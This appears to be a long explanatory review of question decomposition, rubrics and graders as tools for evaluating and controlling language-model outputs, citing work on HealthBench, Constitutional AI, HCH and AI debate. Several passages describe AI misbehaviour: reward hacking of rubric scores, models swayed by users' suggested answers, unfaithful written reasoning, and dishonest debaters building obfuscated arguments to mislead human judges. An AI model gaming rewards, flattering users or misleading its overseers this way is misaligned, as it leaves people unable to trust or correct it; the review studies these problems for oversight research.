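# Question decomposition as a method for model self-evaluation and output control

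## What question decomposition is and why it might control a model

Question decomposition means replacing one hard question with several easier sub-questions whose answers should together settle it. Auditors, for example, go through a company account by account before they sign off on the whole. A language model can split a question in order to answer it. It can also split the question of whether a piece of writing is good enough, and then grade the writing on each sub-question. Developers now use such grades in training, so the choice of sub-questions can change what a model later writes.

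*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applies decomposition to question answering. One question is whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. In factored decomposition, the model first writes a list of sub-questions, some of which depend on the answers to others. Here, the sub-questions are how many members each band had and whether those two numbers are equal. The model answers each sub-question that doesn't depend on another in a separate context containing only that sub-question. It then copies the answers into the sub-questions that need them, drops or edits the remaining sub-questions, and repeats the process until it marks the list as finished. In the last step, recomposition, the model receives the original question with all the sub-questions and their answers, and gives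 its final answer.

### Goals, plans and standards of quality

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that their two-year-old has a fever and asks what to do and how much medicine to give. The model could decompose at least three things here, each in a different way.

The goal is what should be true at the end, which here means that the child gets better and, if the illness is serious, sees a doctor in time. Decomposing a goal means asking what conditions must be met to achieve it. Their order matters little, but completeness matters a great deal, because if the list omits a necessary condition, the goal can fail even when every listed condition is met.

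The steps of a plan depend on one another. In a plan for giving a child medicine, the parent takes the child's temperature, looks for warning signs, weighs the child, works out the dose from the weight, gives it, and checks again some hours later. A reviewer cannot judge the dose without knowing the child's weight, and an error in weighing affects every later step. Sub-questions about a plan therefore have to include the answers to earlier ones, as cross-references do in factored decomposition.

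A standard of quality concerns the reply that the chatbot sends back. Its parts are criteria: sub-questions about an output, usually with a yes or no answer. Here dependence is a nuisance. A reply in lovely clear English may still omit the warning signs, and the verdict on the English should not colour the verdict on the warning signs. For the fever question a short list of criteria might look like this (the example is an invention for illustration, and no substitute for medical advice):

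| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Names the signs that need urgent care | 5 |
| Explains that the dose depends on body weight | 3 |
| Uses plain language | 2 |
| States a dangerously high dose | −5 |

Such a list is a rubric, and a rubric whose criteria are all answered yes or no is also a checklist. The last line is a negative criterion, so a reply that meets it loses points. Each line is nearly atomic (an atomic criterion tests exactly one requirement). "Names the warning signs and explains the dose in plain language" would combine three requirements, and nobody could tell from a "no" which of them the reply had missed. Coverage is the share of the goal's important parts that the criteria capture. Aggregation is the rule that turns the verdicts into one score, for instance by adding the weights of the criteria the reply meets.

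The weights are opinions. Giving the warning signs a weight of 5 and plain language a weight of 2 means judging a clumsy reply that includes the signs to be better than a readable one that omits them. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) made the same point about the much larger question of which of two public transit designs is better. They split it into each design's usefulness, cost and risks, then split each of those again, down to waiting times and disruption from construction. They noted that combining the answers takes value judgements about how much each benefit counts and which risks a city should accept. People still have to make those judgements, but decomposition makes them explicit so that others can dispute them.

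### Graders, rewards and reinforcement learning

When developers have thousands of replies to check, they use a grader, a language model that receives the parent's question, the reply and the criteria, and returns a verdict on each criterion. One criterion might be whether the reply names the signs that need urgent care. Papers also call the grader a judge or verifier. An alternative is holistic judgement, in which the grader reads the reply and gives one overall verdict, such as seven out of ten.

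Reinforcement learning is the form of training that uses grades of a model's replies to change the model. The model writes several replies to the same question, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A scoring procedure gives each reply a number, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how likely each next word is, to make high-reward replies more probable and low-reward replies less probable. Over many rounds, the model becomes more likely to write whatever kinds of replies have earned high rewards.

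The result of training then depends on where the score comes from, and Christiano and colleagues sorted tasks by that source. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can judge a demonstration of driving. No such signal exists for the transit system, because one person cannot take in all the relevant information and the real results arrive years later. Developers who use a convenient substitute, such as users' reported satisfaction, risk training a system that is good at getting users to report satisfaction. Christiano and colleagues proposed building the missing signal from easier pieces. A human expert picks useful sub-questions, copies of the model answer them, the expert combines the answers, and the model trains on the result.

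The fever question falls somewhere in the middle of this range. No program can check the reply against an answer key, as it could with a sum. A paediatrician could grade one reply in a few minutes, but not the many thousands that a training run produces. The usual solution has been to have people compare pairs of replies, then train a second model to predict which reply people would prefer. This model gives each reply a holistic score. Rubric-based reinforcement learning instead uses the reply's score on the rubric as the reward.

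### From school rubrics to a rubric for every prompt

Teachers use rubrics to mark essays and students use them to plan essays. Both uses have carried over to language models, which can receive the criteria before or after they write. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces rubrics to educational measurement and sets four requirements for using them with language models. The criteria must be put into words, organised explicitly, and divided into independent units, and an evaluator must be able to check each unit separately and reproduce the result. The survey also takes from education a distinction between levels of detail. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions such as accuracy and style, and an atomic rubric breaks everything down into propositions that are either true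 of the text or not.

Constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic, was an influential early step away from the overall mark. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a chatbot that declines harmful requests and explains why, without asking people to label harmful replies. They wrote 16 principles for each of the method's two stages. In the first stage, a model answered a prompt that invited harm, then four times criticised its answer in the light of a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it. The researchers then trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, a model compared two answers under a randomly drawn principle, for example by choosing the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers used about 183,000 of these comparisons, along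 with human comparisons of helpfulness, to train the model that supplied the reward.

Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than those Anthropic had trained on human labels alone, though their instructions also told them to favour answers that explained themselves over evasive ones. A smaller observation in the paper is more relevant to control. When the trained models turned out preachy and accusatory, Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage this, and the behaviour seemed to improve, though they report this as an impression, not a measurement. The approach is appealing because developers could change a model's behaviour by editing a sentence and retraining. They can't do the same with tens of thousands of human labels, because nobody can read through them and say what they jointly reward.

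Constitutional AI is only a forerunner of rubric-based training. The researchers chose its principles ad hoc and used the same ones for every prompt, and each comparison was still an overall verdict on two answers under a single principle. A grader asked which reply a wise and polite person would give to the worried parent might well pick the better one, but the principle doesn't mention body weight or warning signs. Checking for those requires criteria written for this particular question.

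HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known collection of criteria of that sort. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for comparing models, and contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending in a message for the model to answer. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians across 60 countries developed its 48,562 criteria; *ClinConsensus* (2026) puts the median at 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and one that takes away 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The criterion about a dangerous dose in the fever rubric is of the same type.

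In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) test their own company's medical assistant on the benchmark and give an example of how such a rubric can lower a score. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is bleeding into a joint and that the patient's blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician within the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 if the reply never directs the clinician to emergency help. The assistant recommended fluids and clotting factor but gave no dose and did not say to call anyone. It earned 7 points and lost 10, for a total of −3 out of a possible 25, which HealthBench's scoring rule raises to zero. A reader marking on general impression could easily have given this reply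 a decent grade, because it was detailed and mostly sensible.

Separate verdicts also show where a system falls short, which an overall score cannot do. Agnoli and colleagues put HealthBench questions to Google and had OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 grade nearly 3,500 of the AI-written summaries that appear above the search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall, but 54.2% on the criteria for accuracy and only 21.6% on those for completeness, so leaving things out was evidently a bigger weakness than getting things wrong. Where the physicians had foreseen a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries made it.

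OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which according to *InclusionMed* (2026) has 525 cases built around clinicians' own queries, again each with its own rubric. Rubrics for single prompts are now also used in training, where physicians are too slow and too expensive to write them all. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write rubrics for about 110,000 prompts, with more than 30 criteria on average for medical and writing tasks, and used the scores as rewards.

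### The argument for control

Control here means that a developer can determine what a model's outputs will be like by choosing the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) write that rubrics are attractive because people can read them and because they give more control over training than a grader's unexplained judgment of overall quality. They add that a rubric score is still a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the developer wants. Whether controlling the proxy also controls what the developer wants depends on five premises.

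1. The question can be settled through its parts. Someone who knew the true answer to every relevant sub-question about the reply to the parent would know whether the reply was good, with nothing left over that only shows in the whole.

2. The written criteria cover the goal. A complete set of sub-questions may exist without anyone having written it down. The four fever criteria contain nothing about how long to wait before a second dose, so a reply that gets this wrong can still earn full marks.

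3. A grader judges each criterion more accurately than it judges the whole, and the answers add up. "Does the reply name the signs that need urgent care?" should be easier to get right than "Is this a good reply?", and the aggregation rule should turn the verdicts into a higher score for the better reply.

4. The grader is independent enough of the model it grades. If both have picked up the same mistaken belief about a safe dose, the model will state the dangerous figure and the grader will pass it, however well the physician worded the negative criterion.

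5. All of this still holds once a model is trained on the score. A rubric that ranks ordinary replies correctly may stop doing so after training has searched through thousands of replies for whatever raises the number, including replies that raise it without being any better, which is known as reward hacking.

How many of the five premises a developer needs depends on how the criteria are used. Pasting the fever criteria into the chatbot's instructions requires a sound list and a model that follows it, but no grader. Grading finished replies, as HealthBench does, also depends on the accuracy of the verdicts and the independence of the grader. All five premises have to hold only when the score is used as a reward. That use could also give the most control, because the criteria then shape the model itself and keep affecting its replies after the list is removed from the prompt.

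## Whether a hard question can be answered through its parts

The first of the five premises is that someone who knew the answers to the sub-questions would know the answer to the whole question. Factual questions are good for testing this because researchers already have the right answers and can count a model's mistakes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used them to compare three ways of working through questions such as whether the bands The Shins formed before Paramore.

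In a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning step by step in ordinary prose before it answers, all in one response. In single-context decomposition, which the paper calls chain-of-thought decomposition, the model also writes everything in one response, but as sub-questions followed by their answers (e.g. the Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004). In factored decomposition, the procedure from the LostAlone example, the model answers each sub-question in a separate call that contains only that sub-question.

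The separate calls matter because a language model's next word can depend on anything earlier in its text. If a user adds "I think it was Paramore", that remark can influence every step of a chain of thought, but it isn't included in the call that looks up when The Shins formed.

### Accuracy, faithfulness and a user's hint

Radhakrishnan and colleagues drew 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA contain questions that take several steps, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA collects questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They tested a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, built on the same base as its 2023 chatbot Claude 1.3. They gave it the same 14 questions as worked examples under each method.

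Besides accuracy, the researchers wanted to measure faithfulness, the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Nobody can observe this directly, so they changed the reasoning or the prompt and looked at the effect on the answers.

| | Chain of thought | Single-context decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
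| Answers that changed after someone corrupted a step (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy under a biasing context, average of the two tests below (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |
| User suggests a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Every worked example has the answer "A" (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

The same model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning. Factored decomposition therefore improved accuracy only about a third as much as chain of thought did. Even on questions chosen because they are easy to break into parts, answering the parts separately was less accurate than reasoning about them together.

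For the second row, a separate call to the model inserted a mistake into one step of the reasoning. The model then rewrote everything after that step and answered again. If the answer stays the same, the written reasoning probably didn't determine it, although the model may also have corrected the mistake along the way. The answer changed much more often with both kinds of decomposition than with a chain of thought. But Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two thirds of the corrupted samples contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer, so 33.6% is well short of full reliance on the written steps. They also cut the reasoning off early to see how soon the model reached its final answer. Single-context decomposition was hardly better than a chain of thought on this test, while factored decomposition needed noticeably more of its reasoning.

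Nearly all of the difference in the third row comes from the test in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Single-context decomposition uses the same format of sub-questions and answers as factored decomposition, yet it lost 29.1 points. That is more than chain of thought lost, and more than the 16.6 points the model lost when it saw worked examples and answered without reasoning. The format evidently gave no protection against the user's hint. Keeping the hint out of the calls that answered the sub-questions helped, but only partially, presumably because the calls that list the sub-questions and choose the final answer still contain it.

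Isolation also removes context that the model needs. Some of its sub-questions made no sense without the original question, and it sometimes repeated them unchanged and still got no answer. In a further experiment, this loss of context could be mistaken for an improvement. Users introduced themselves and their opinions, then asked about philosophy, politics or language technology. A model indifferent to their opinions should disagree with them half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with factored decomposition and in only 4.7% with a chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't count this as a success in reducing flattery, because the model was openly trying to work out what the user believed, and probably failed only because its sub-questions left out the relevant details. The same problem could affect the parent with the feverish child, if a sub-question about the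 dose doesn't mention the child's weight.

### Later models

These results come from one model, now several generations old. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on 1,433 factual questions from six sets. They prepared a list of sub-questions for each question, so the models did not have to find a good split themselves. They also checked each list by hand to make sure that correct answers to the parts guaranteed a correct answer to the whole. For example, one question asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Its sub-questions ask for the founding members, then their capitals, then the northernmost of those capitals.

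Each model answered every question directly, then with the whole list of sub-questions in one call, then with one call per sub-question. The older and smaller models improved a lot. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 31.7% to 61.0% on one question set when it answered the sub-questions in separate calls. Separate calls lowered the accuracy of the three strongest models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, by as much as 7.8 points. Putting the whole list in one call made little difference on average.

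Madhwal and colleagues suspect that these models have already learned to take such steps. GPT-5.1 also ran with its built-in reasoning switched on, so its "direct" answers may well have involved some splitting. A list of sub-questions adds no facts, so if a model lacks the date a band formed, a separate call asking for it won't supply it.

The decomposed answer was more useful as a check on the direct one. When the two disagreed, the direct answer was often wrong, and simply replying "I don't know" then picked out errors better than standard methods of estimating a model's uncertainty. Correct direct answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro were in some cases more than 50 times as common where the two answers agreed as where they didn't, though part of that ratio only reflects how often they agree. Splitting a question correctly gives a model a second route to the same answer, so it can check itself by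 comparing the two even when the second route is no better than the first.

Tests of faithfulness have meanwhile become more exact. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studies small artificial tasks in which a model receives a problem e₁, writes an intermediate step e₂ and then gives an answer. The stricter definition of faithfulness requires replacing e₂ with a step that doesn't follow from e₁. A model that reasons step by step then gives the answer that follows from the altered e₂, while one that skips the step still gives the answer to e₁. Checking only that the step and the answer are right for every problem could miss this difference, because a model could write a correct e₂ but work out the answer directly from e₁. The 2023 corruption test was a rough version of the replacement test.

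*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) intervenes inside the model to measure how much of the written reasoning's effect on the answer passes through each layer. The pattern differs from model to model. Making a model larger without training it specifically to reason does not make its written reasoning more faithful. The models the paper describes include small ones such as Qwen3-0.6B, so the largest reasoning models could behave differently. The finding that separate contexts weaken a user's hint is from 2023 and may not carry over to newer models.

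### Factored cognition and HCH

The sub-questions are fairly obvious when a question is about bands or capitals. Factored cognition is the much broader idea that sophisticated thinking in general can be divided into many small, mostly independent tasks. The term comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course on AI safety, illustrates it with a question from theoretical physics, about what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry breaks spontaneously. Someone who knows no physics can't answer this in 15 minutes. Suppose they get 100 assistants, each with the knowledge of an average person and 15 minutes to spend, and each assistant gets another 100, so that there are 10,000 people at the bottom level. Would some number of levels be enough to answer the question, even though nobody works for longer than 15 minutes or sees the whole problem?

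HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") is the limit of this process. A person answers a question with the help of simulated copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Nobody could run such a tree, but the training method of Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei approximates it over many rounds, using a human expert and copies of a model. If HCH could answer any question, human judgement could in principle provide a training signal for tasks that no person can judge alone.

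An explanation of a statement s is a list of statements s₁, s₂, … sₙ, together with the claim that if all of them are true, then s is true. Each statement in the list can have its own explanation, which produces a tree. More precisely, the hypothesis is that the correct answer to every question has a tree in which a human judge can verify every leaf, or statement at the end of a branch.

This means only that a good split exists, but HCH requires the people in the tree to find it. Mathematicians may spend three centuries looking for a proof that any careful student could check. The difference between a split existing and someone finding it also matters for rubrics. When a physician writes the criteria for the fever question, the grader receives a finished split and only has to check the reply against it. A model that writes its own criteria has to find the split first, which takes more understanding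 of fevers.

Splitting a task into parts can lose information that matters only to the whole. *AGISF Week 4* describes how OpenAI trained a model to summarise books by summarising each page, then repeatedly combining and summarising the results until one summary covered the whole book. Most of the summaries were good, but the method can miss the overall plot, according to the course summary. This seems plausible because a detail on page 10 may not matter until page 300, so a summary of page 10 alone could easily omit it.

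The course summary also mentions Garry Kasparov's 1999 online chess game against a large crowd of amateurs, whom strong players helped to coordinate. Kasparov won, which the summary presents as a sign that one player's better intuitions can be worth more than many people's parallel effort. But the crowd chose its moves by vote, which isn't the same as dividing the game into sub-questions.

People also lose time when they take over half-finished work. In a relay experiment, participants took turns working on problems under a time limit. One of them, whose account appears with *solving math problems by relay*, compared taking over a problem to returning to one of their own after a long break. Unless the previous person wrote down what they tried and what to do next, the newcomer spends much of their time working that out.

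### The dispute over problem factorisation

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has argued that real problems are mostly hard to split in this way. He accepts that assembly lines and competitive markets divide up production very well, but he thinks there are few ways to divide a problem so that the people working on each part need to know little about the other, and that these are hard to find. Anyone who could find them reliably would make a fortune, and companies would run far better than they do. A scheme for supervising AI through decomposition would fail if it met even one sub-problem that nobody could split.

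The test of decomposition is whether a group can succeed without anyone doing a large part of the thinking, and the success of large organisations doesn't show that it can. They achieve things that no individual could, but Wentworth argues that a hundred people also put in a hundred times the hours.

Others blame the failures of organisations on conflicting interests. Employees want credit, promotion and bigger budgets, and they slant what they report to get them. In economic theory, much of the cost of organising people disappears once everyone wants the same thing, as copies of one person or one model might. Wentworth replies that in the start-ups of about twenty people where he had worked, most of the staff did want the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He concedes that AI developers can work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy of a model, whereas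 a company has to teach it to each employee.

Personal experience of start-ups is weak evidence about trees of identical models, and the theory on the other side is no more direct. Wentworth has a better argument about omissions, which is that someone who doesn't know which questions to ask can't tell from the answers that one is missing. Defenders of HCH suggest that the tree could spend over 99% of its effort checking itself, with rival teams criticising one another's work, but someone who can't distinguish an expert from an impressive fraud won't get far by asking more people whom to trust. The defenders reply that a careful team would at least recognise its limits and say so, rather than give a confident wrong answer. That may be true of a good team, but the premise then depends on how well people notice gaps, and splitting a question doesn't make them better at it.

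### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even a good tree may be too large to check in full. Debate is a proposal for checking only part of it. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and one of them splits its case into sub-claims. The other picks the sub-claim it considers false, and they keep narrowing the dispute this way until it is simple enough for a human to judge. The judge then has to check only one path through the tree. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such a shortcut is needed because a computation that is short in a form an AI can judge may be far too long for the AI to write out in a form a person can judge.

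The shortcut works only if the honest debater knows which sub-claim is false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people, many about physics problems, and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an "obfuscated argument". Such an argument has very many steps, a few of which are wrong, and reaches a wrong conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

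Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits. Mathematicians can show that it is not prime but cannot find its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no prime factors picks a suitable number X and makes two sub-claims, that no factor is below X and that none is above it. At least one must be false, but to know which, the honest debater would have to know something about where the factors lie, which nobody can work out. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors.

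The physics debates had no such solution. Barnes and Christiano describe how to build an obfuscated argument for almost any answer. The debater chooses a plausible sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about as likely true as false if the answer is wrong. They argue for it, use it to support the answer, and repeat this many times. If the answer is wrong, some of the sub-claims will almost certainly be false, and the debater can use them without knowing which ones are false.

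Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest argument trees for two physics problems, and each tree reached around 30 statements before it was half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to side with the honest debater. If an argument depends on 100 steps all being right, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 37% chance of holding. A judge who checks a handful of steps will find them all correct in an honest argument, and almost always in an obfuscated one too.

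Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for them to search for a flaw, or so robust that it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. Long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence even if the expert can't give reasons that a layperson could check one by one. This is a more basic problem than the difficulty of finding a flaw, because part of what the expert knows may never have consisted of steps.

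Christiano later took a more moderate view of the danger. He thought debate and his own training method were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major new ideas, in large part because of obfuscated arguments. Still, he saw little sign that these arguments were a practical problem for supervising systems only modestly better than people, where researchers were struggling mostly with more mundane difficulties. But the absence of trouble so far is weak evidence, since a researcher working on debate has acknowledged that most later experiments were too limited to detect the problem.

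### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits the question into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a sub-claim whose probability it disputes, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If the prover has built an argument with a flaw that it can't locate, the estimator can choose probabilities that the prover cannot tell apart from the correct ones. The prover can then do no better than chance at guessing whether an estimate is too high or too low, and the scoring rule gives it close to nothing for lying.

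The drawback is that honest provers are sure to win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its sub-claims change slightly. Such arguments exist wherever enough independent pieces of evidence support the conclusion, but a long proof in which every line has to be right isn't stable. The method discourages dishonest arguments, but it doesn't establish how many true answers have an argument that would succeed.

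*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of questions and shows how stability reduces the checking needed. Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice, a debater, says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, no more than half of them do, so Alice has misreported at least one sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, picks at random from the papers she listed as supporting the claim. His chance of picking a misreported one is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, or one in four, so a few tries will probably expose her. If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him point this out, and Alice then loses, even if she was telling the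 truth.

Li and colleagues measure this fragility with a number ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds case. At each level of the tree, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim, so in a tree d levels deep, his chance of ending at a false one is at least 1 in ρᵈ. With 99 papers per level and three levels, the tree has about 970,000 endpoints, but ρᵈ is only 64, and a modest multiple of 64 debates will almost certainly catch Alice. Bob can follow this procedure whatever Alice does, and the guarantee holds for each individual question. The 2025 protocol's guarantee held only on average, and the estimator's best strategy could depend on the prover's.

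They also prove that no protocol that only asks people for verdicts, without using anything about how people reach them, can find the flaw with substantially fewer than ρᵈ questions. Better rules alone will therefore not solve the problem of fragile arguments. The proofs also treat the human verdict at the end of each path as correct by definition, so if people share a prejudice about some kind of statement, the debate will arrive at the prejudiced answer.

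In a plan for giving a child medicine, one mistake in weighing the child makes the dose wrong. But the plan has only about six steps, so a reviewer can check them all. Most rubrics are also small enough to check in full. A grader with eleven criteria reads every one and doesn't have to choose which to examine. The difficulty returns when a single criterion depends on a large argument. Checking "Gives the right dose for the child's weight" takes one multiplication and a look at the label, while "Recommends the better of the two transit designs" depends on many smaller questions about costs, risks and waiting times. A grader that answers yes to the second criterion has made a holistic judgement, even though the question appears on a checklist.

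## How a goal or plan is turned into a list of criteria

A physician writing criteria for the fever question can draw on years of treating sick children. A language model usually gets only the parent's message and an instruction to list criteria for grading a reply, with points for each. It returns a list within seconds, so developers can generate one for every question in a training set.

Some criteria follow directly from the message. The parent asks what to do and how much medicine to give, so the reply should cover both. The signs that need urgent care carry the most weight in the fever rubric, but the message doesn't mention them, so that criterion has to come from the goal behind the message. A model that only splits up the wording of a request will miss such criteria. To find them, it has to know how attempts to reach the goal go wrong.

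### What makes a good criterion

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, gave a model fairly typical instructions for writing criteria. Each criterion should be atomic and self-contained. A criterion that names Ottawa is better than "Mentions the capital city of Canada", because a grader can check it without knowing geography or searching the web. Words like "good" and "high-quality" are too vague to check. By these standards, "Gives the right dose for the child's weight" should also state the permitted range.

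Splitting can remove context that a criterion needs, as it did with some sub-questions in factored decomposition. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited good answers so that each broke known criteria, then asked graders to find exactly those criteria. When an answer broke only one criterion, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 26.8% of cases if it saw each criterion alone, and in 30.8% if it also saw the headings above the criterion in an outline of the rubric.

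The list as a whole should cover the goal and contain no duplicates. Shen and colleagues derive a formula that shows why duplicates add so little. Suppose that a rubric has m equally weighted criteria, each of which favours the better of two answers by an average margin μ, with random error of variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two criteria. The probability that the rubric picks the worse answer is then at most

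exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ])).

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and every extra criterion lowers this limit. If ρ is 0.5, twenty criteria lower it slightly less than two independent ones would. The formula also assumes that every criterion favours the better answer at least a little. A criterion that favours the worse answer makes the evaluation worse, even if its errors are independent of the others'.

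Finally, criteria should separate better answers from worse ones. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) recommends the shortest rubric that does this and covers the task, leaving out basic criteria that any existing model would pass. This is sensible for comparing models, but riskier when the rubric is used as a reward in training. If every current model tells the parent to call a doctor when the child gets worse, a criterion for this advice doesn't help compare them. But if the rubric leaves it out, a model in training could stop giving the advice and lose no points.

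### Sources of criteria

Besides the prompt, a model can base its criteria on sample answers, expert rubrics for similar questions, or the differences between strong answers. Shen and colleagues compared most of these sources by using the resulting rubrics to pick the better of two answers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024, wrote the criteria and did the grading. One test, JudgeBench, supplied 350 pairs of answers to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The other contained about 10,200 pairs, each labeled with the answer people preferred.

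| Source of the criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench (%) | GPT-4o, human preferences (%) | Llama, JudgeBench (%) | Llama, human preferences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (holistic judgement) | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Differences between strong answers | 67.6 | 66.4 | 56.9 | 66.3 |
| Recursive Rubric Decomposition | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

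Both graders did much worse with criteria written from the prompt alone than with no criteria. Random guessing would score 50%, so scores near 42% probably reflect ties, which occur when both answers meet the same criteria. Adding sample answers helped a lot, because they show the model what real answers get right and wrong. But these rubrics and those based on differences between strong answers each beat holistic judgement in only one of the four columns. A list of reasonable criteria evidently doesn't guarantee a better verdict than asking which answer is better.

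Newer models do better with the prompt alone. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write criteria in one attempt, without sample answers. Judging by those criteria identified the better answer 71.1% of the time on average across nine sets of answer pairs, counting ties as half correct. No holistic judgement is reported alongside this figure for comparison.

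*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) retrieves expert-written rubrics for the questions most similar to the new one and shows them to the model as examples. For HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by physicians, it used 20 examples. Without examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B wrote criteria that matched the physicians' poorly. With them, its criteria matched better and were better at separating good answers from bad. However, the bad answers were easy to spot, because a model had written them to satisfy criteria from unrelated questions. The method also only works where experts have already written rubrics for similar questions.

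Dhole also tested how specific the criteria need to be. Graders preferred the good answer more often with the physicians' criteria for that question than with 37 criteria shared across many questions or five general headings such as accuracy and completeness. Good and bad answers both tended to pass the general criteria, so many comparisons ended in ties.

### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

In February 2026 Shen and colleagues turned this observation into a procedure. If many different answers pass a criterion, it is too coarse and should be split. Recursive Rubric Decomposition works as follows:

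1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four answers to the prompt. A model reads the prompt and all eight answers and proposes a first list of criteria, 7.4 on average for JudgeBench.
2. A grader checks every answer against every criterion. If more than two of the eight answers pass a criterion, the model proposes exactly two narrower ones.
3. Filters reject a proposal that means much the same as an existing criterion (the instructions set the limit at 70% overlap) or the opposite of one. They also reject criteria that favour answers from Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, over answers from GPT-4o.
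4. The cycle repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. Finally, a weighting rule reduces the influence of criteria whose verdicts tend to agree.

Suppose six of eight replies to the parent explain that the dose depends on body weight. The model might split this point into two criteria, "Tells the parent to weigh the child instead of guessing from age" and "Explains how to calculate the dose from the weight and the label". A third, "Says that heavier children need more medicine", would probably count as a duplicate. On JudgeBench, the lists grew to about 20 criteria by the third round, and grew more for complex questions than for simple ones.

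In the table, GPT-4o gains 17.7 points over holistic judgement on JudgeBench and 6.6 on human preferences. Most of the JudgeBench gain came with the sample answers, since rubrics written from them in one attempt reached 66.8%. Splitting and filtering the rubrics raised accuracy to 70.0% with equal weights, and the weighting rule added the last 3.3 points. On human preferences, splitting and filtering mattered more, with accuracy of 71.2% at equal weights against 64.7% for rubrics written in one attempt. The JudgeBench result also depends heavily on which model writes the sample answers. With equal weights, accuracy was 66.6% when Gemini wrote them all, but only 57.4% when GPT-4o did, barely above the 55.6% it reached with no criteria. Much of the gain on JudgeBench therefore came from showing GPT-4o the work of another strong model, which may have contained correct solutions that GPT-4o hadn't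 found.

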